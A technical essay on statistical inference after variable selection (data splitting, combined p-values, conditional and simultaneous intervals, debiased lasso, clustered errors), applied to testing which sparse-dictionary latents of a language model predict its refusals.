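Fei and Li applied the method to 1,459 people from a Boston study, of whom 708 had lung cancer. The 13,663 predictors were demographic variables, 6,829 genetic variants, and the interaction of each variant with having ever smoked. They used 1,000 splits and a Bonferroni correction for all the predictors. Nine coefficients were significant, all of them interactions with smoking. The debiased lasso found two significant coefficients, one of which was among the nine.

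The selector had kept one of the nine in 25% of splits, two in 8–9% each, and the other six in at most 2% each. If all nine coefficients are really non-zero, a selector with the sure screening property should have kept all nine in nearly every split. So if the findings are true, the sure screening assumption used to establish them was badly wrong in this dataset.

The estimates may still describe real associations, but these are conditional on a small, changing set of other predictors. The nine variants come from only three genes, and people often inherit nearby variants together, so some of the nine could be stand-ins for others, as latent B is for latent A.

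Two of the nine standard errors also look too small. Geneticists usually code a variant as 0, 1 or 2 copies. With that coding, its interaction with smoking has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the standard error of its coefficient in a logistic regression on 1,459 people should be at least about 2/√1,459, or 0.052. The paper reports 0.02 for the most significant interaction and 0.04 for another. If their standard errors were 0.08, which is typical of the other seven, neither interaction would pass the Bonferroni threshold.

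Fei and Li also compared how much of the variation in the outcome different models explained. Demographic variables alone explained 9.4%. Adding the nine interactions raised this to 11.7%, while adding the two found by the debiased lasso instead raised it to 10.2%. They appear to have used the same people to find the interactions and to compare the models, which is the double dipping that splitting was meant to prevent. A new sample would be a better test.

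### Combining p-values instead

An older approach combines the splits' p-values. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann, 2009) describes using a single split as a "p-value lottery", because it amounts to drawing one p-value at random from all those that different splits would give. In each split, the method multiplies each selected latent's p-value from the refit by the number of latents selected, and gives every other latent a p-value of 1. A latent's combined p-value can then be twice the median of its p-values over all splits.

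Doubling the median p-value gives a valid test however strongly the splits depend on each other. Twice the median is at most 5% only if at least half of the splits have p-values of at most 2.5%. If the latent has no effect and each split's p-value is valid, the expected share of such splits is at most 2.5%. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its expected value divided by that level, so the probability that the share reaches one half is at most 2.5%/50%, or 5%.

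The same argument works for other quantiles. For example, an analyst can take the 10th percentile of the p-values and multiply it by 10. Picking the quantile that gives the best result would be another form of selection, so Meinshausen and colleagues correct for it. Their recommended version searches all quantiles from the 5th percentile up, scales each one in this way, and multiplies the smallest result by 1 − log(0.05), which is about 4. It performed better than twice the median in their simulations.

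Those simulations had 71 or 100 observations and up to 4,088 predictors. With a single split, the familywise error rate often exceeded the nominal 5%. Combining 50 splits kept it within 5% in all but a few settings and usually found slightly more of the real predictors. In a study of 287 DNA segments, the combined method tested 195 candidate short sequences and found one that was significantly related to how strongly a protein binds to the DNA, while a single split found none.

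For a long list of latents, Meinshausen and colleagues also show how to control the false discovery rate. Because the p-values can depend on each other in any way, the guarantee includes a factor of about log p + 1/2, where p is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents this factor is about 10, so a researcher who wants a false discovery rate of 10% has to run the procedure at about 1%.

These p-values still test full-model coefficients, so they rely on screening to keep every real predictor. Dezeure and colleagues show that if each of B splits misses a real predictor with probability δ, the familywise error rate is at most α + Bδ. With 50 splits and δ = 0.1%, a nominal 5% becomes 10%. With δ = 10%, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. For a single irrelevant latent, if the analyst uses twice the median p-value, the Markov argument gives a better bound of α + 2δ, regardless of the number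 of splits.

The median is also less sensitive than the mean to occasional misses. If the selector misses A in 10% of splits, latent B can get very small p-values in those splits without much effect on its median p-value. The version that searches over quantiles is less protected, because B can be significant at 5% if its adjusted p-values are below about 0.00125 in a tenth of the splits.

Using the median would have changed the conclusions of the lung-cancer study. With the same selector, none of the nine interactions could have been significant, because each was left out of most splits and so would have had a median p-value of 1. With the version that searches over quantiles, at most three could have been significant, because it requires small p-values in at least 5% of splits and only three were selected that often.

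Dezeure and colleagues explain how to turn combined p-values into a confidence interval by keeping every coefficient value that the combined test doesn't reject. For a 90% interval based on twice the median p-value, the analyst computes a 95% interval in each split and keeps the values that lie in more than half of these intervals. A split that doesn't select the latent counts as having an interval that contains every value, so a latent selected in fewer than half of the splits gets a combined interval that covers the whole number line.

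Highly correlated latents are difficult for all these methods because different splits may choose different members of the same group. Meinshausen (2014), in *Group-bound*, instead proposes a lower limit on the total size of a group's coefficients. This limit can show that two latents matter together even when the data are not enough to determine which one is responsible. It is valid for any pattern of correlation among the predictors and needs no beta-min condition, but it requires knowing the form of the noise distribution. Limits for individual predictors are often very loose.

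### How much the doubling costs

A rule that is valid for every possible dependence between splits is usually too cautious for the dependence that actually occurs. Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, illustrate this with a simple model in which each split produces a z-score and all the z-scores are jointly normal. Suppose each has a mean of 2, and the z-scores from any two splits have a correlation of 0.5, which is the correlation between the means of two random halves of a dataset. Their model then gives the following power for a one-sided 5% test:

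| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| One split | 64% |
| Average of 200 splits, with the exact threshold | 88% |
| Twice the median p-value over many splits | about 52% |

Doubling the median p-value does worse than using a single split here. If there is no effect, it rejects only about 0.3% of the time instead of 5%. It makes the answer reproducible but greatly reduces power.

The exact threshold in the second row depends on the model's assumption of joint normality. Each split's z-score can be normal even when their average is not. Guo and Shah give an example in which one half of the data determines the direction in which a set of means seems to differ from zero, and the other half tests that direction. The average z-score over 200 splits is clearly non-normal even in large samples. They also prove that comparing an average z-score with the usual normal threshold can double the false-positive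 rate, for example from 5% to 10%. Fei and Li's average avoids this problem because, under their assumptions, all the splits estimate the same coefficient and the choice of set has no effect in the limit.

Guo and Shah's solution is to estimate the dependence from the data. For 1,000 prompts and 200 splits, their procedure is:

1. Calculate the z-score from each of the 200 splits and average them.
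2. Draw 600 smaller samples of 144 prompts each, and repeat the whole 200-split analysis in every one. This gives a table of 600 rows and 200 columns.
3. Rank all 120,000 z-scores in the table and replace each with the standard normal value for its rank. The individual entries now have the distribution they would have if there were no effect, while the dependence within each row remains.
4. Average each row, and reject the null hypothesis if the average from step 1 exceeds the 95th percentile of the row averages.

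Without the rank transform in step 3, a real effect would also raise the z-scores in the smaller samples, which would raise the threshold and reduce power. As the sample grows, the false-positive rate approaches the nominal 5%, provided that each split's z-score has a known distribution under the null hypothesis and the distribution of the average z-score converges.

Applying this to latents is difficult for two reasons. Every split must test the same null hypothesis, which again requires the full-model coefficient and good screening. The procedure also repeats the selection on samples of 144 prompts, leaving only about 72 for choosing among 16,384 latents. A selector that works on 500 prompts could easily miss real predictors with 72, and the dependence in the smaller samples might then poorly approximate the dependence in the full sample.

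### Changing the target

Another option is to replace the full-model coefficient with an average over only the sets that the splits selected. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a central limit theorem for averages of this kind. His main example is a government that trains a model to predict which households will be poor 13 years later. The government needs to know the accuracy of its own trained models rather than an ideal model, so the target is the average accuracy of the models from the different splits. Every observation gets used for evaluation, and the interval is narrower than one from a single split.

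For a latent, the corresponding target would be the average of its projection coefficients over the selected sets. If 10% of the splits missed latent A, the target for latent B would be 0.08 instead of 0. This approach requires whatever the splits learn from the data to converge to some limit as the sample grows, although the limit can be anything and convergence can be slow. A selector that keeps switching between two nearly equivalent latents would violate this condition. The approach does not require sure screening or a correct linear model.

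Fava also finds that ordinary normal intervals can have too little coverage when the analyst compares the performance of two models, and develops a separate interval for that case. LOCO makes this kind of comparison, between prediction errors with and without a latent, so averaging LOCO scores over splits and adding the usual margin could give intervals that are too narrow.

All of these methods leave some randomness when the number of splits is finite. Fava provides a measure of how reproducible a p-value is, which an analyst can use to judge whether someone else with the same data but different random splits would be likely to reach the same conclusion. If not, the remedy is to run more splits.

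## How does splitting compare with other corrections for selection?

Averaging over splits recovers the precision that a single split loses, but only if the selector finds nearly every real predictor. Several other methods avoid setting half the data aside, but most require the analyst to know how the predictors were selected, how the noise is distributed, or both.

### Conditioning on the selection

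Conditional selective inference uses all the data for both selection and estimation. The analyst corrects for the selection by working out how the estimate varies across only the datasets that would have led to the same selection.

The simplest case is a winner among independent, normally distributed z-scores. Suppose the top latent scores 7 and the runner-up scores l. Given which latent won and the value of l, the winner's score follows a truncated normal distribution, a normal curve with everything below l cut off. The 90% interval runs from L to U, the true values μ at which

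[1 − Φ(7 − μ)] / [1 − Φ(l − μ)]

equals 0.05 and 0.95 respectively, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The ordinary interval would be 5.4 to 8.6.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | 5.3 to 8.6 |
| 6.5 | 0.9 to 8.4 |
| 6.9 | −23.0 to 7.4 |

Conditioning on selection barely changes the ordinary interval for a clear winner, but it makes the interval for a narrow winner uselessly wide. This happens even when the winner's z-score is 7, which is very strong evidence of a real effect, because conditioning discards the fact that the latent scored above 6.9 and keeps only its lead of 0.1. A latent with a true value of −23 would still have a lead of at least 0.1 in 5% of the rare cases where it passed 6.9.

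For a small lead d, the interval is about 3/d wide, and small leads are common enough to make the average width infinite. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves the corresponding result for the lasso. An interval that conditions on both the selected predictors and the signs of their coefficients always has infinite expected width. If the interval conditions only on the selected predictors, its expected width is finite when the lasso keeps just one predictor. In the paper's simulations, however, it was usually infinite unless the lasso kept almost all or almost none of the predictors. An interval with infinite expected width can still be short most of the time, but the 99th percentile of the width is about ten times the 90th.

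Lee, Sun and colleagues derived the lasso intervals in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013). They showed that the lasso selects a given set of predictors with given signs exactly when the responses satisfy a list of linear inequalities. With everything else about the data held fixed, these inequalities restrict a coefficient's estimate to a range, so it again follows a truncated normal distribution. Dropping the condition on the signs gives narrower intervals, but the analyst must then compute a range for every sign pattern, and ten latents have 1,024 patterns. According to *A parametric distribution for exact post-selection inference with data carving* (2023), linear inequalities also describe several other selectors, including marginal screening, which ranks predictors by their individual association with the outcome.

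Lee and colleagues applied the method to a diabetes dataset in which the lasso kept four predictors. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were nearly the same as the ordinary ones, while those from splitting were 1.41 times as wide. One predictor was significant by the ordinary interval but not by any of the corrected ones.

These results assume normally distributed noise with a known variance. The variance is hard to estimate when there are more predictors than observations, and a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal isn't normally distributed.

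Adding random noise to the data before selecting partly solves the problem of wide intervals. Neufeld and colleagues report that very little noise makes the intervals much narrower. In their simulations with regression trees, randomised selection gave narrower intervals than splitting for the same quality of selection. However, this method requires deriving a new conditional distribution for each selection rule.

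### Covering every possible selection

In 2013, Berk and colleagues proposed intervals wide enough to simultaneously cover every coefficient in every regression the analyst might choose. They therefore cover the coefficients of whichever regression the analyst selects. The targets are projection coefficients, as in splitting.

Ten candidate predictors give 5,120 such coefficients. In the diabetes example, the simultaneous intervals were 1.36 times as wide as the ordinary ones, slightly narrower than those from splitting. But 16,384 latents give about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sets of ten, and a Bonferroni correction for all their coefficients gives a multiplier of about 12.9 standard errors. The exact multiplier is smaller because the coefficients overlap, but with splitting, 2.58 standard errors are enough to cover all ten selected coefficients at once, or about 3.65 after allowing for the halved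 sample.

The original intervals assumed normal noise. Kuchibhotla and colleagues later developed versions that need neither normal noise nor a correct linear model.

### Dividing the information differently

Splitting uses the selection half of the data only to choose predictors and discards the rest of its information. Data carving recovers that information by selecting on one part of the data, then estimating on all of it, conditional on the selection. Neufeld and colleagues note that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting, but it requires a known selection rule and there is little general software for it.

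Data thinning divides each observation instead of dividing the sample. If Y is normal with mean μ and known variance σ², the analyst draws independent noise ζ with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

Y_sel = εY + ζ and Y_est = Y − Y_sel.

The two parts are jointly normal and their covariance is ε(1 − ε)σ² − ε(1 − ε)σ² = 0, so they are independent. A share ε of the information about μ is used for selection and the rest for estimation. The method works even with one measurement per candidate, when splitting is useless.

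Similar methods exist for Poisson, binomial and some other distributions, but not for a single yes-or-no outcome, such as one refusal label. If a researcher independently samples ten replies to each prompt, the number of refusals per prompt is binomial and can be thinned, which amounts to using some replies for selection and the others for estimation. The conclusions would then hold for those particular prompts, because selection and estimation use the same ones.

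Data fission also divides each observation, but it allows the two parts to be dependent and uses the distribution of the second part given the first. It can handle yes-or-no outcomes, although the coefficient of interest is often hard to extract from that distribution.

Both methods depend on assumptions about the noise. Neufeld and colleagues clustered 1,000 blood cells of a single type and tested which genes differed between the clusters. Thinning gave p-values that were still somewhat too small, probably because the assumed distribution of the gene counts was wrong.

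### Estimating the full-model coefficients

The debiased lasso doesn't correct for selection. It starts from a lasso fit β̂ on all the candidates and removes most of the bias caused by shrinkage:

b = β̂ + M Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂)/n,

where X holds the predictors, y the responses, and M is an approximate inverse of the predictors' covariance matrix. Every latent gets an estimate of its full-model coefficient and an approximately normal interval, whether or not the lasso kept it. An analyst who reports only the best few still has to correct for having searched them all.

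The method works without a selection rule or normal noise, but it requires the linear model to be correct and very few coefficients to be non-zero. The usual theory requires the number of non-zero coefficients to be small compared with √n/log p, which is only about 3 for 1,000 prompts and 16,384 latents. M also takes a lot of computation, since one common approach runs a separate lasso regression of each latent on all the others.

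A newer method also targets full-model coefficients, but corrects for the selection directly. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *TwinPoSI*, control the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their targets. The steps are:

1. Fit the lasso to the data and estimate the noise variance.
2. Simulate 20 new sets of responses from the fitted model, refit each one, and use the variation to build an initial interval for every predictor.
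3. Simulate further datasets, called statistical twins, and repeat the selection and the intervals on each. The true coefficients are known in these twins, so the analyst can count how many intervals miss.
4. Widen all the intervals by the same amount until the average share of misses in the twins is at most the target, such as 10%. Apply that widening to the real data.

Unlike knockoffs, which compare predictors with synthetic copies to control false discoveries in a list, this gives an interval for each selected predictor.

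Wang and colleagues also show that a predictor's full-model and projection coefficients can have opposite signs. They simulated 1,500 observations of 303 predictors, one of which had a full-model coefficient of 1. In one dataset, the lasso missed 61 weak predictors correlated with this one, and this predictor's projection coefficient was −0.598. Over 100 datasets, splitting gave it an interval entirely below zero 52% of the time and never one entirely above zero. TwinPoSI's interval was entirely above zero 94% of the time and entirely below zero the other 6%. The debiased lasso never gave an interval entirely below zero, but 44% of its intervals included zero.

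TwinPoSI's formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With B twins, the false coverage rate is at most the target plus √(π/8B), plus an error that vanishes in large samples. The default for 1,000 observations is seven twins, which adds 24 percentage points to a 10% target. Reducing this to one point would take about 3,900 twins. The observed rates were below 10% in the main simulations, so the bound is probably pessimistic. The guarantee also assumes that the share of misses estimated from the twins isn't systematically too low, which Wang and colleagues admit is hard to check in real applications. If a language model's refusals depend on latents in a way that the fitted model doesn't capture, the twins could be misleading.

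### Exploration that nobody recorded

The table compares what each method requires. The widths are averages from a simulation by Wang and colleagues with 300 observations and 100 predictors, five of which had real effects. The linear model was correct, which favours the last two methods.

| Method | Must the selection rule be known? | Must the noise distribution be known? | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
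| Splitting | No | No | 0.316 |
| Conditional inference after the lasso | Yes | Yes | 1.119 |
| Simultaneous intervals | No, but all candidates must be listed | Not in newer versions | 1.588 |
| Carving | Yes | Usually | Not tested |
| Thinning | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Fission | No | Yes, at least in part | 0.319 |
| Debiased lasso | No | No, but the linear model must be correct | 0.374 |
| TwinPoSI | Yes, as a program that can be rerun | Approximately | 0.231 |

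Conditional inference, carving and TwinPoSI all need a known selection rule, so they can't be used after unrecorded exploration. Simultaneous intervals allow any choice among the listed regressions, however the researcher made it. But researchers often go outside the list, for instance by merging two latents into one predictor or changing what counts as a refusal after reading some replies. Thinning and fission allow this kind of exploration if the assumed noise model is correct. Of these methods, only splitting allows it without a list of candidates or a noise model.

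### P-values for regions of an image

Researchers have already applied conditional inference to neural networks. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) tests the regions that a saliency map highlights as important to an image classifier's output. It extends a 2022 method by Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi for networks that segment images.

In their main example, a network highlights part of a brain scan, and the test asks whether the average brightness there differs from the same part of a healthy person's scan. The network chose that part by looking at the scan, so an ordinary test would be biased. The correction has three steps:

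1. Vary the difference in average brightness, z, while holding everything else about the two scans fixed. This traces a straight line through the space of possible images.
2. Follow the line through the network. Many image networks consist of operations that are linear in pieces, so each saliency value is a series of straight segments in z. The algorithm can therefore find every range of z in which the network would highlight exactly the same region.
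3. Compare the observed z with a normal distribution truncated to those ranges.

For one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. In simulations with images of pure noise, the corrected test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%.

Following the whole line can require running the network many times. Using only the segment that contains the observed image is faster and still valid, but has less power. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by calculating the highest and lowest p-values that the unexplored part of the line could produce. The search can stop once both are on the same side of 5%.

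The randomness in these tests comes from the pixels. Each scan is a fixed true image plus independent normal noise with known variance, so a small p-value means that the highlighted part of this scan differs from the healthy one by more than pixel noise would explain. It doesn't show that the network's output depends on that region. In the refusal example, the randomness comes from which prompts the researcher sampled, and the question is whether a latent predicts refusal across prompts of that kind. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens with no natural equivalent of pixel noise. Shiraishi and colleagues correctly object that splitting can't assess a single instance, but a claim about prompts in general doesn't require that.

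### When fresh prompts are cheap

All these alternatives are meant to get more out of a fixed sample. A researcher who studies a language model can often generate more data instead. After selecting latents on 500 prompts, the researcher could draw 2,000 new prompts and run the model on them. The standard errors would be half as large as with 500 estimation prompts, and the researcher would not need a noise model or a recorded selection rule. The new prompts must come from the same source as the original 500, because a different mix would change the projection coefficients.

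The trade-off matters again when labels are expensive, for example when experts have to judge whether each reply gives dangerous help. With 1,000 labels, conditional inference could at best make the intervals 29% narrower than an even split would. But splitting allows any method of selection, so the researcher may be able to use an automated judge to label the prompts for selection and keep all 1,000 expert labels for estimation. The automated judge's errors might lead to a worse choice of latents, but they wouldn't make the intervals invalid.

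## Do the guarantees hold when the predictors are a model's activations?

Statisticians developed data splitting for predictors such as age, income or the activity of a gene. A latent is a more unusual measurement, because two trained networks compute its value from the text of a prompt. This alone does not invalidate the guarantee. The difficulties come from how researchers collect prompts and how information is spread across latents.

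### Frozen networks, random prompts

If developers finished training the chat model and the dictionary before the researcher drew any prompts, each latent is a fixed function of the prompt, x_j = f_j(prompt). If the prompts are also independent draws from one population, the pairs of latent values and refusal labels are independent draws too, and the refit is an ordinary regression with random predictors. The single-split proof still applies, however complicated the functions f_j are, because it doesn't depend on where the predictors come from.

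*Models as Approximations II* (2016), the sequel to the paper by Buja and colleagues, extends the theory of projection coefficients to almost any type of regression. A researcher can therefore also refit with logistic regression, in which case the target is the best logistic approximation the selected latents allow. In both cases, random regressors "should be treated as random."

The interval applies to one model, one dictionary and one population of prompts. It doesn't cover a fine-tuned version of the model or a dictionary trained from another random start, because the data come from only one model and one dictionary. The argument for its validity also requires the model and dictionary to be fixed independently of the sample, so it fails if the researcher tunes the dictionary on the same prompts.

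### What a representation leaves out

Even a valid interval describes the latents rather than the full prompt. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) works out how this substitution affects the results when an analyst uses a representation as a set of controls. In the main example, an economist studies how the price of a cardigan affects demand. The cardigan's colour may affect both price and demand, but it appears mainly in the photograph, and the network that turns the photograph into numbers may represent it imprecisely.

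A similar question about refusals is how much it changes the refusal rate to wrap a request in a fictional story. The treatment D is 1 for requests with a story and 0 for plain ones, Z is the request itself, and X is the list of latents computed from the request alone. The analysis needs two functions:

- **The outcome regression** g gives the expected refusal rate for each framing and request.
- **The balancing weight** α corrects for the fact that some requests come with a story more often than others. It is 1/e for requests with a story and −1/(1 − e) for plain ones, where e is the probability that a request of that kind comes with a story. Averaging refusals with these weights gives the effect of the story.

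Let g* and α* be the versions that use the full request, and g_X and α_X the versions that use only the latents. They lead to the effects θ* and θ_X, and the gap between these is

θ* − θ_X = E[(g* − g_X)(α* − α_X)].

Suppose half of the requests are dangerous and the latents don't encode whether a request is dangerous. A story accompanies 80% of dangerous requests and 20% of harmless ones. Without a story, the model refuses 80% of dangerous requests and 30% of harmless ones. A story lowers both rates by 20 percentage points.

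| Prompt | Share of prompts | Error in g | Error in α | Share × product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, dangerous | 40% | 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.03 |
| Story, harmless | 10% | −0.4 | 3 | −0.12 |
| Plain, dangerous | 10% | 0.4 | −3 | −0.12 |
| Plain, harmless | 40% | −0.1 | 0.75 | −0.03 |

The last column adds up to −0.30. The true effect is −0.20, but the analysis with latents gives +0.10, so stories seem to make refusals more common.

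The proof subtracts one effect, E[g_Xα_X], from the other, E[g*α*]. The difference is the expected product of the two errors, E[(g* − g_X)(α* − α_X)], plus two cross terms, E[g_X(α* − α_X)] and E[α_X(g* − g_X)]. Both cross terms are zero because g_X and α_X are the best approximations to g* and α* that can be computed from D and X, so their errors are uncorrelated with every function of D and X.

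The gap is a product of two errors, so the latents cause bias only when both are present. If the researcher had added stories to requests at random, α* and α_X would be equal, and the latents would give the right effect even though they don't encode danger at all. In general, the bias is at most the product of the two errors' root-mean-square sizes. Here those sizes are 0.2 and 1.5, and the bias reaches the bound of 0.3.

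For a fixed representation, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that the usual interval from debiased machine learning is valid for θ_X. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the data into several folds.
2. For each fold, learn g_X and α_X from the other folds with any flexible method.
3. For each observation in the fold, compute the predicted effect, g_X(1, X) − g_X(0, X), and add α_X times the error of the predicted outcome.
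4. Average these scores over all the data, and get the standard error from their variation.

The theorem requires that the observations are independent, that the outcomes and weights don't have very heavy tails, and that the product of the two learning errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. The last condition holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), so neither function has to be learned very precisely. The interval also covers θ* if the gap is negligible compared with the standard error. Data on Y, D and X can't reliably show whether the gap is that small, because that would require learning g* and α* from the raw text, which the representation was meant to make unnecessary.

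When the gap may matter, the paper recommends asking how much omitted information would overturn the conclusion. It applies this to 186,335 weekly price changes for 7,725 clothing and shoe products on Amazon. Seven combinations of text, images and tabular attributes define seven different targets. The estimated price responses range from −1.167 to −1.137, with standard errors of about 0.018. Even with the two errors aligned in the worst possible way, the conclusion that demand is elastic would fail only if the omitted information accounted for 13.2% of both the unexplained variation in the outcome and the mean square of the balancing weight. For comparison, removing the images and attributes from the tuned representation lowered the explained share of the outcome only from 13.4% to 13.3%.

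### Treating one latent as the treatment

In that setting, the analyst observes the treatment separately from the text. To study latent 9,041, the analyst would instead use that latent as the treatment and the other latents as the controls. The theorem for fixed representations does not cover this extension, and doing it carelessly causes two problems.

The prompt determines the value of every latent, so latent 9,041 can't vary while the whole prompt stays fixed, and there is no full-information effect θ* for the comparison. Many latents are also exactly zero on most prompts, and Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that when a treatment takes a single value with positive probability, the average slope of an unrestricted regression has no balancing weight.

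They solve the problem with zeros by restricting the regressions to a simpler class. The identity, which comes from a general formula for omitted variables in *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021), then holds for any two nested linear classes. For latents, the classes can be linear regressions on a short list of latents and on a longer list that contains it. A latent's balancing weight is the part of the latent that the others on the list can't predict linearly, divided by the variance of that part.

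This works for latents A and B from the earlier example, which have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, with a response equal to A plus noise. With B alone on the list, the best prediction is 0.8B and the weight is B. With both on the list, the best prediction is A and the weight is (B − 0.8A)/0.36. The expected product of the difference in predictions and the difference in weights is −0.8, which equals B's full-model coefficient of 0 minus its projection coefficient of 0.8.

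The extended identity therefore measures how much a projection coefficient would change if the list grew, but it can't show how the list compares with everything in the prompt.

### Prompts that share a template

Researchers often write a few dozen templates and fill each with different words, or treat every token of a prompt as a separate observation. Such observations aren't independent. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give an approximate factor by which the true variance of a coefficient exceeds the textbook one:

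1 + (m − 1) ρ_x ρ_u,

where m is the number of observations in each cluster, ρ_x is the correlation of the predictor within clusters, and ρ_u is the correlation of the regression error within clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) gives a version with a single correlation, that of the product of predictor and error.

Even weak correlations can make the correct standard errors much larger when clusters are large. Cameron and Miller cite a wage regression by Brent Moulton on 18,946 people in 49 US states and areas, with a predictor that was the same for everyone in a state. The error correlation within states was only 0.032, but with an average of 387 people per state, the variance inflation factor was 13.3, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the textbook ones.

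Suppose the refusal study has 50 templates with 20 prompts each, and that ρ_x = 0.6 and ρ_u = 0.3. The factor is then 4.4, so 500 estimation prompts give about as much information as 113 independent ones. A 90% interval that ignores the templates has coverage of about 57%. Adding more variants of each template hardly helps, because with these correlations a template can never give more information than 5.6 independent prompts. Unequal template sizes increase the factor, which rises to about 8 if the templates still average 20 prompts but their sizes have a standard deviation of 20.

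The factor can differ between latents in the same regression. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) simulated 40 clusters of ten observations with an error correlation of 0.77. The factor was 7.94 for a predictor that was constant within each cluster. It was 0.23 for a predictor that varied only within clusters, so the textbook standard error was too large. A latent that tracks a template's topic resembles the first predictor, and a latent that responds to the words filled into the template resembles the second.

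The standard remedy changes the middle of the sandwich formula. The analyst adds up the products of latent and residual within each template and then squares the sums, instead of squaring each prompt's product separately. This allows any pattern of correlation within templates, but it requires many templates. Cameron and Miller say that intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters (here, templates), and that "few" can mean from under 20 to under 50. Splitting 50 templates leaves 25 in each half, which can count as few.

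Correct standard errors don't help if variants of one template end up in both halves. Suppose a latent has no real effect and has the same value on every variant of a template, and the error correlation is still 0.3. If the researcher splits the prompts at random, each template has about ten variants in each half, and the latent's estimates from the two halves correlate at about 0.81. If the latent is selected because its z-score is 4 in one half, its z-score in the estimation half will average about 3.2, even with clustered standard errors. The researcher has to keep all the variants of a template in the same half. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues similarly keep all of a product's price changes in the same fold of their Amazon data and cluster the standard errors by product.

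For token-level data, the prompt (or the template, if there is one) is the cluster. Correlation between tokens probably fades with distance, which would make the factor smaller than the formula suggests. But if the outcome is refusal, all 100 tokens of a prompt share one label, and if the latent is also constant over the prompt, 100,000 rows from 1,000 prompts contain no more information than 1,000 rows. Recording each latent once per prompt, as in the refusal example, avoids this problem.

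### Latents that overlap

Dictionaries can contain several latents for similar concepts. If two selected latents have correlation r and no other latent is involved, each coefficient's standard error is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. This factor is 1.7 at r = 0.8 and 7.1 at r = 0.99.

Suppose two latents each have variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.5, their correlation is 0.99, and the noise has standard deviation 1. With 500 estimation prompts, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.32, and one of the two estimates is negative in about 11% of samples. Their sum has a standard error of only 0.045, so the data determine the pair's joint contribution precisely but provide little information about how to divide it between the latents.

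When the selected latents are strongly correlated, the intervals remain valid in large samples but become wide. In the theory of Rinaldo and colleagues, the bound on the estimation error grows with 1/u², where u is the smallest eigenvalue of the selected latents' covariance matrix. For two latents with unit variance and positive correlation r, u is 1 − r. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.99 therefore makes the bound 400 times larger, while the standard error grows about fourfold. The bound covers the worst case and is probably far too pessimistic here.

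The theory also assumes that the predictors have a continuous distribution, which ensures that the matrix in the refit is always invertible. Latents that are usually zero don't satisfy this assumption. A latent that fires on 0.5% of prompts has an 8% chance of never firing in an estimation half of 500 prompts, in which case its coefficient can't be estimated.

With a single split, the researcher can deal with both problems in advance by using the selection half to drop rare latents and merge near-duplicates into one predictor. Fei and Li's averaged estimator doesn't allow this, because its eigenvalue condition applies to all 16,384 candidates, and one pair of exact duplicates anywhere in the dictionary violates it.

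### Effects spread over many latents

Averaging over splits also requires that few latents have non-zero coefficients and that the selector finds nearly all of them. Fei and Li justify the sparsity assumption with an example from cancer genetics, where a few genes may drive the disease. It is less clear why a language model's refusals should depend on only a few latents.

Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, give a reason to doubt sparsity for raw activations. A network layer typically multiplies its activations z by a matrix A. Replacing z with Qz and A with AQ⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the output does not determine the coordinates of the activations. Sparsity depends on those coordinates. For example, if a response equals the first of two activations, then after a 45-degree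 rotation it equals the sum of both new coordinates divided by √2. Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every Q turns a sparse linear function into one with no sparsity. In an experiment, the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear classifier rose as they applied more random rotations. They conclude that assuming sparsity in the features of a pre-trained network seems unjustified.

The argument is weaker for a dictionary, which is trained to pick out particular directions. But this training makes few latents active on each prompt, which is a different kind of sparsity from having few non-zero coefficients. A model might refuse one request because of a latent for explosives and another because of a latent for forged documents. A regression across all prompts would then need hundreds of non-zero coefficients, even though each prompt involves only a few latents.

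For example, suppose 400 uncorrelated latents with variance 1 each have a coefficient of 0.02, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Another latent has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.03 with each of the 400. In a selection half of 500 prompts, each of the 400 has an expected z-score of about 0.4, while the irrelevant latent has one of about 5 because it is correlated with all of them. The selector would keep the irrelevant latent and miss nearly all of the 400. When the irrelevant latent is alone in the regression, its projection coefficient is 0.24, twelve times each real effect. With 1,000 prompts, an averaged estimate would lie about seven standard errors from the full-model coefficient of zero. As with latent B, an interval from a single split would correctly cover the projection coefficient.

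Another obstacle is that dictionaries reproduce activations only approximately, and the model can use the part they miss. No selector can choose that part, because it isn't among the candidates. If the model does use it, even a regression on all 16,384 latents would still give projection coefficients.

Schulte and colleagues propose replacing sparsity with the assumption that the activations lie near a surface of much lower dimension, a property that still holds after a change of coordinates. This assumption can justify using activations as controls when estimating the effect of some other treatment, but it doesn't help identify which individual latents matter.

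### Very large values

Both theories assume bounded predictors, although Rinaldo and colleagues say sufficiently light tails would also be enough. Fei and Li consider the assumption reasonable because analysts usually normalise their predictors. But some activations in language models are far larger than the rest, and dividing by the standard deviation leaves an outlier just as extreme relative to the other values.

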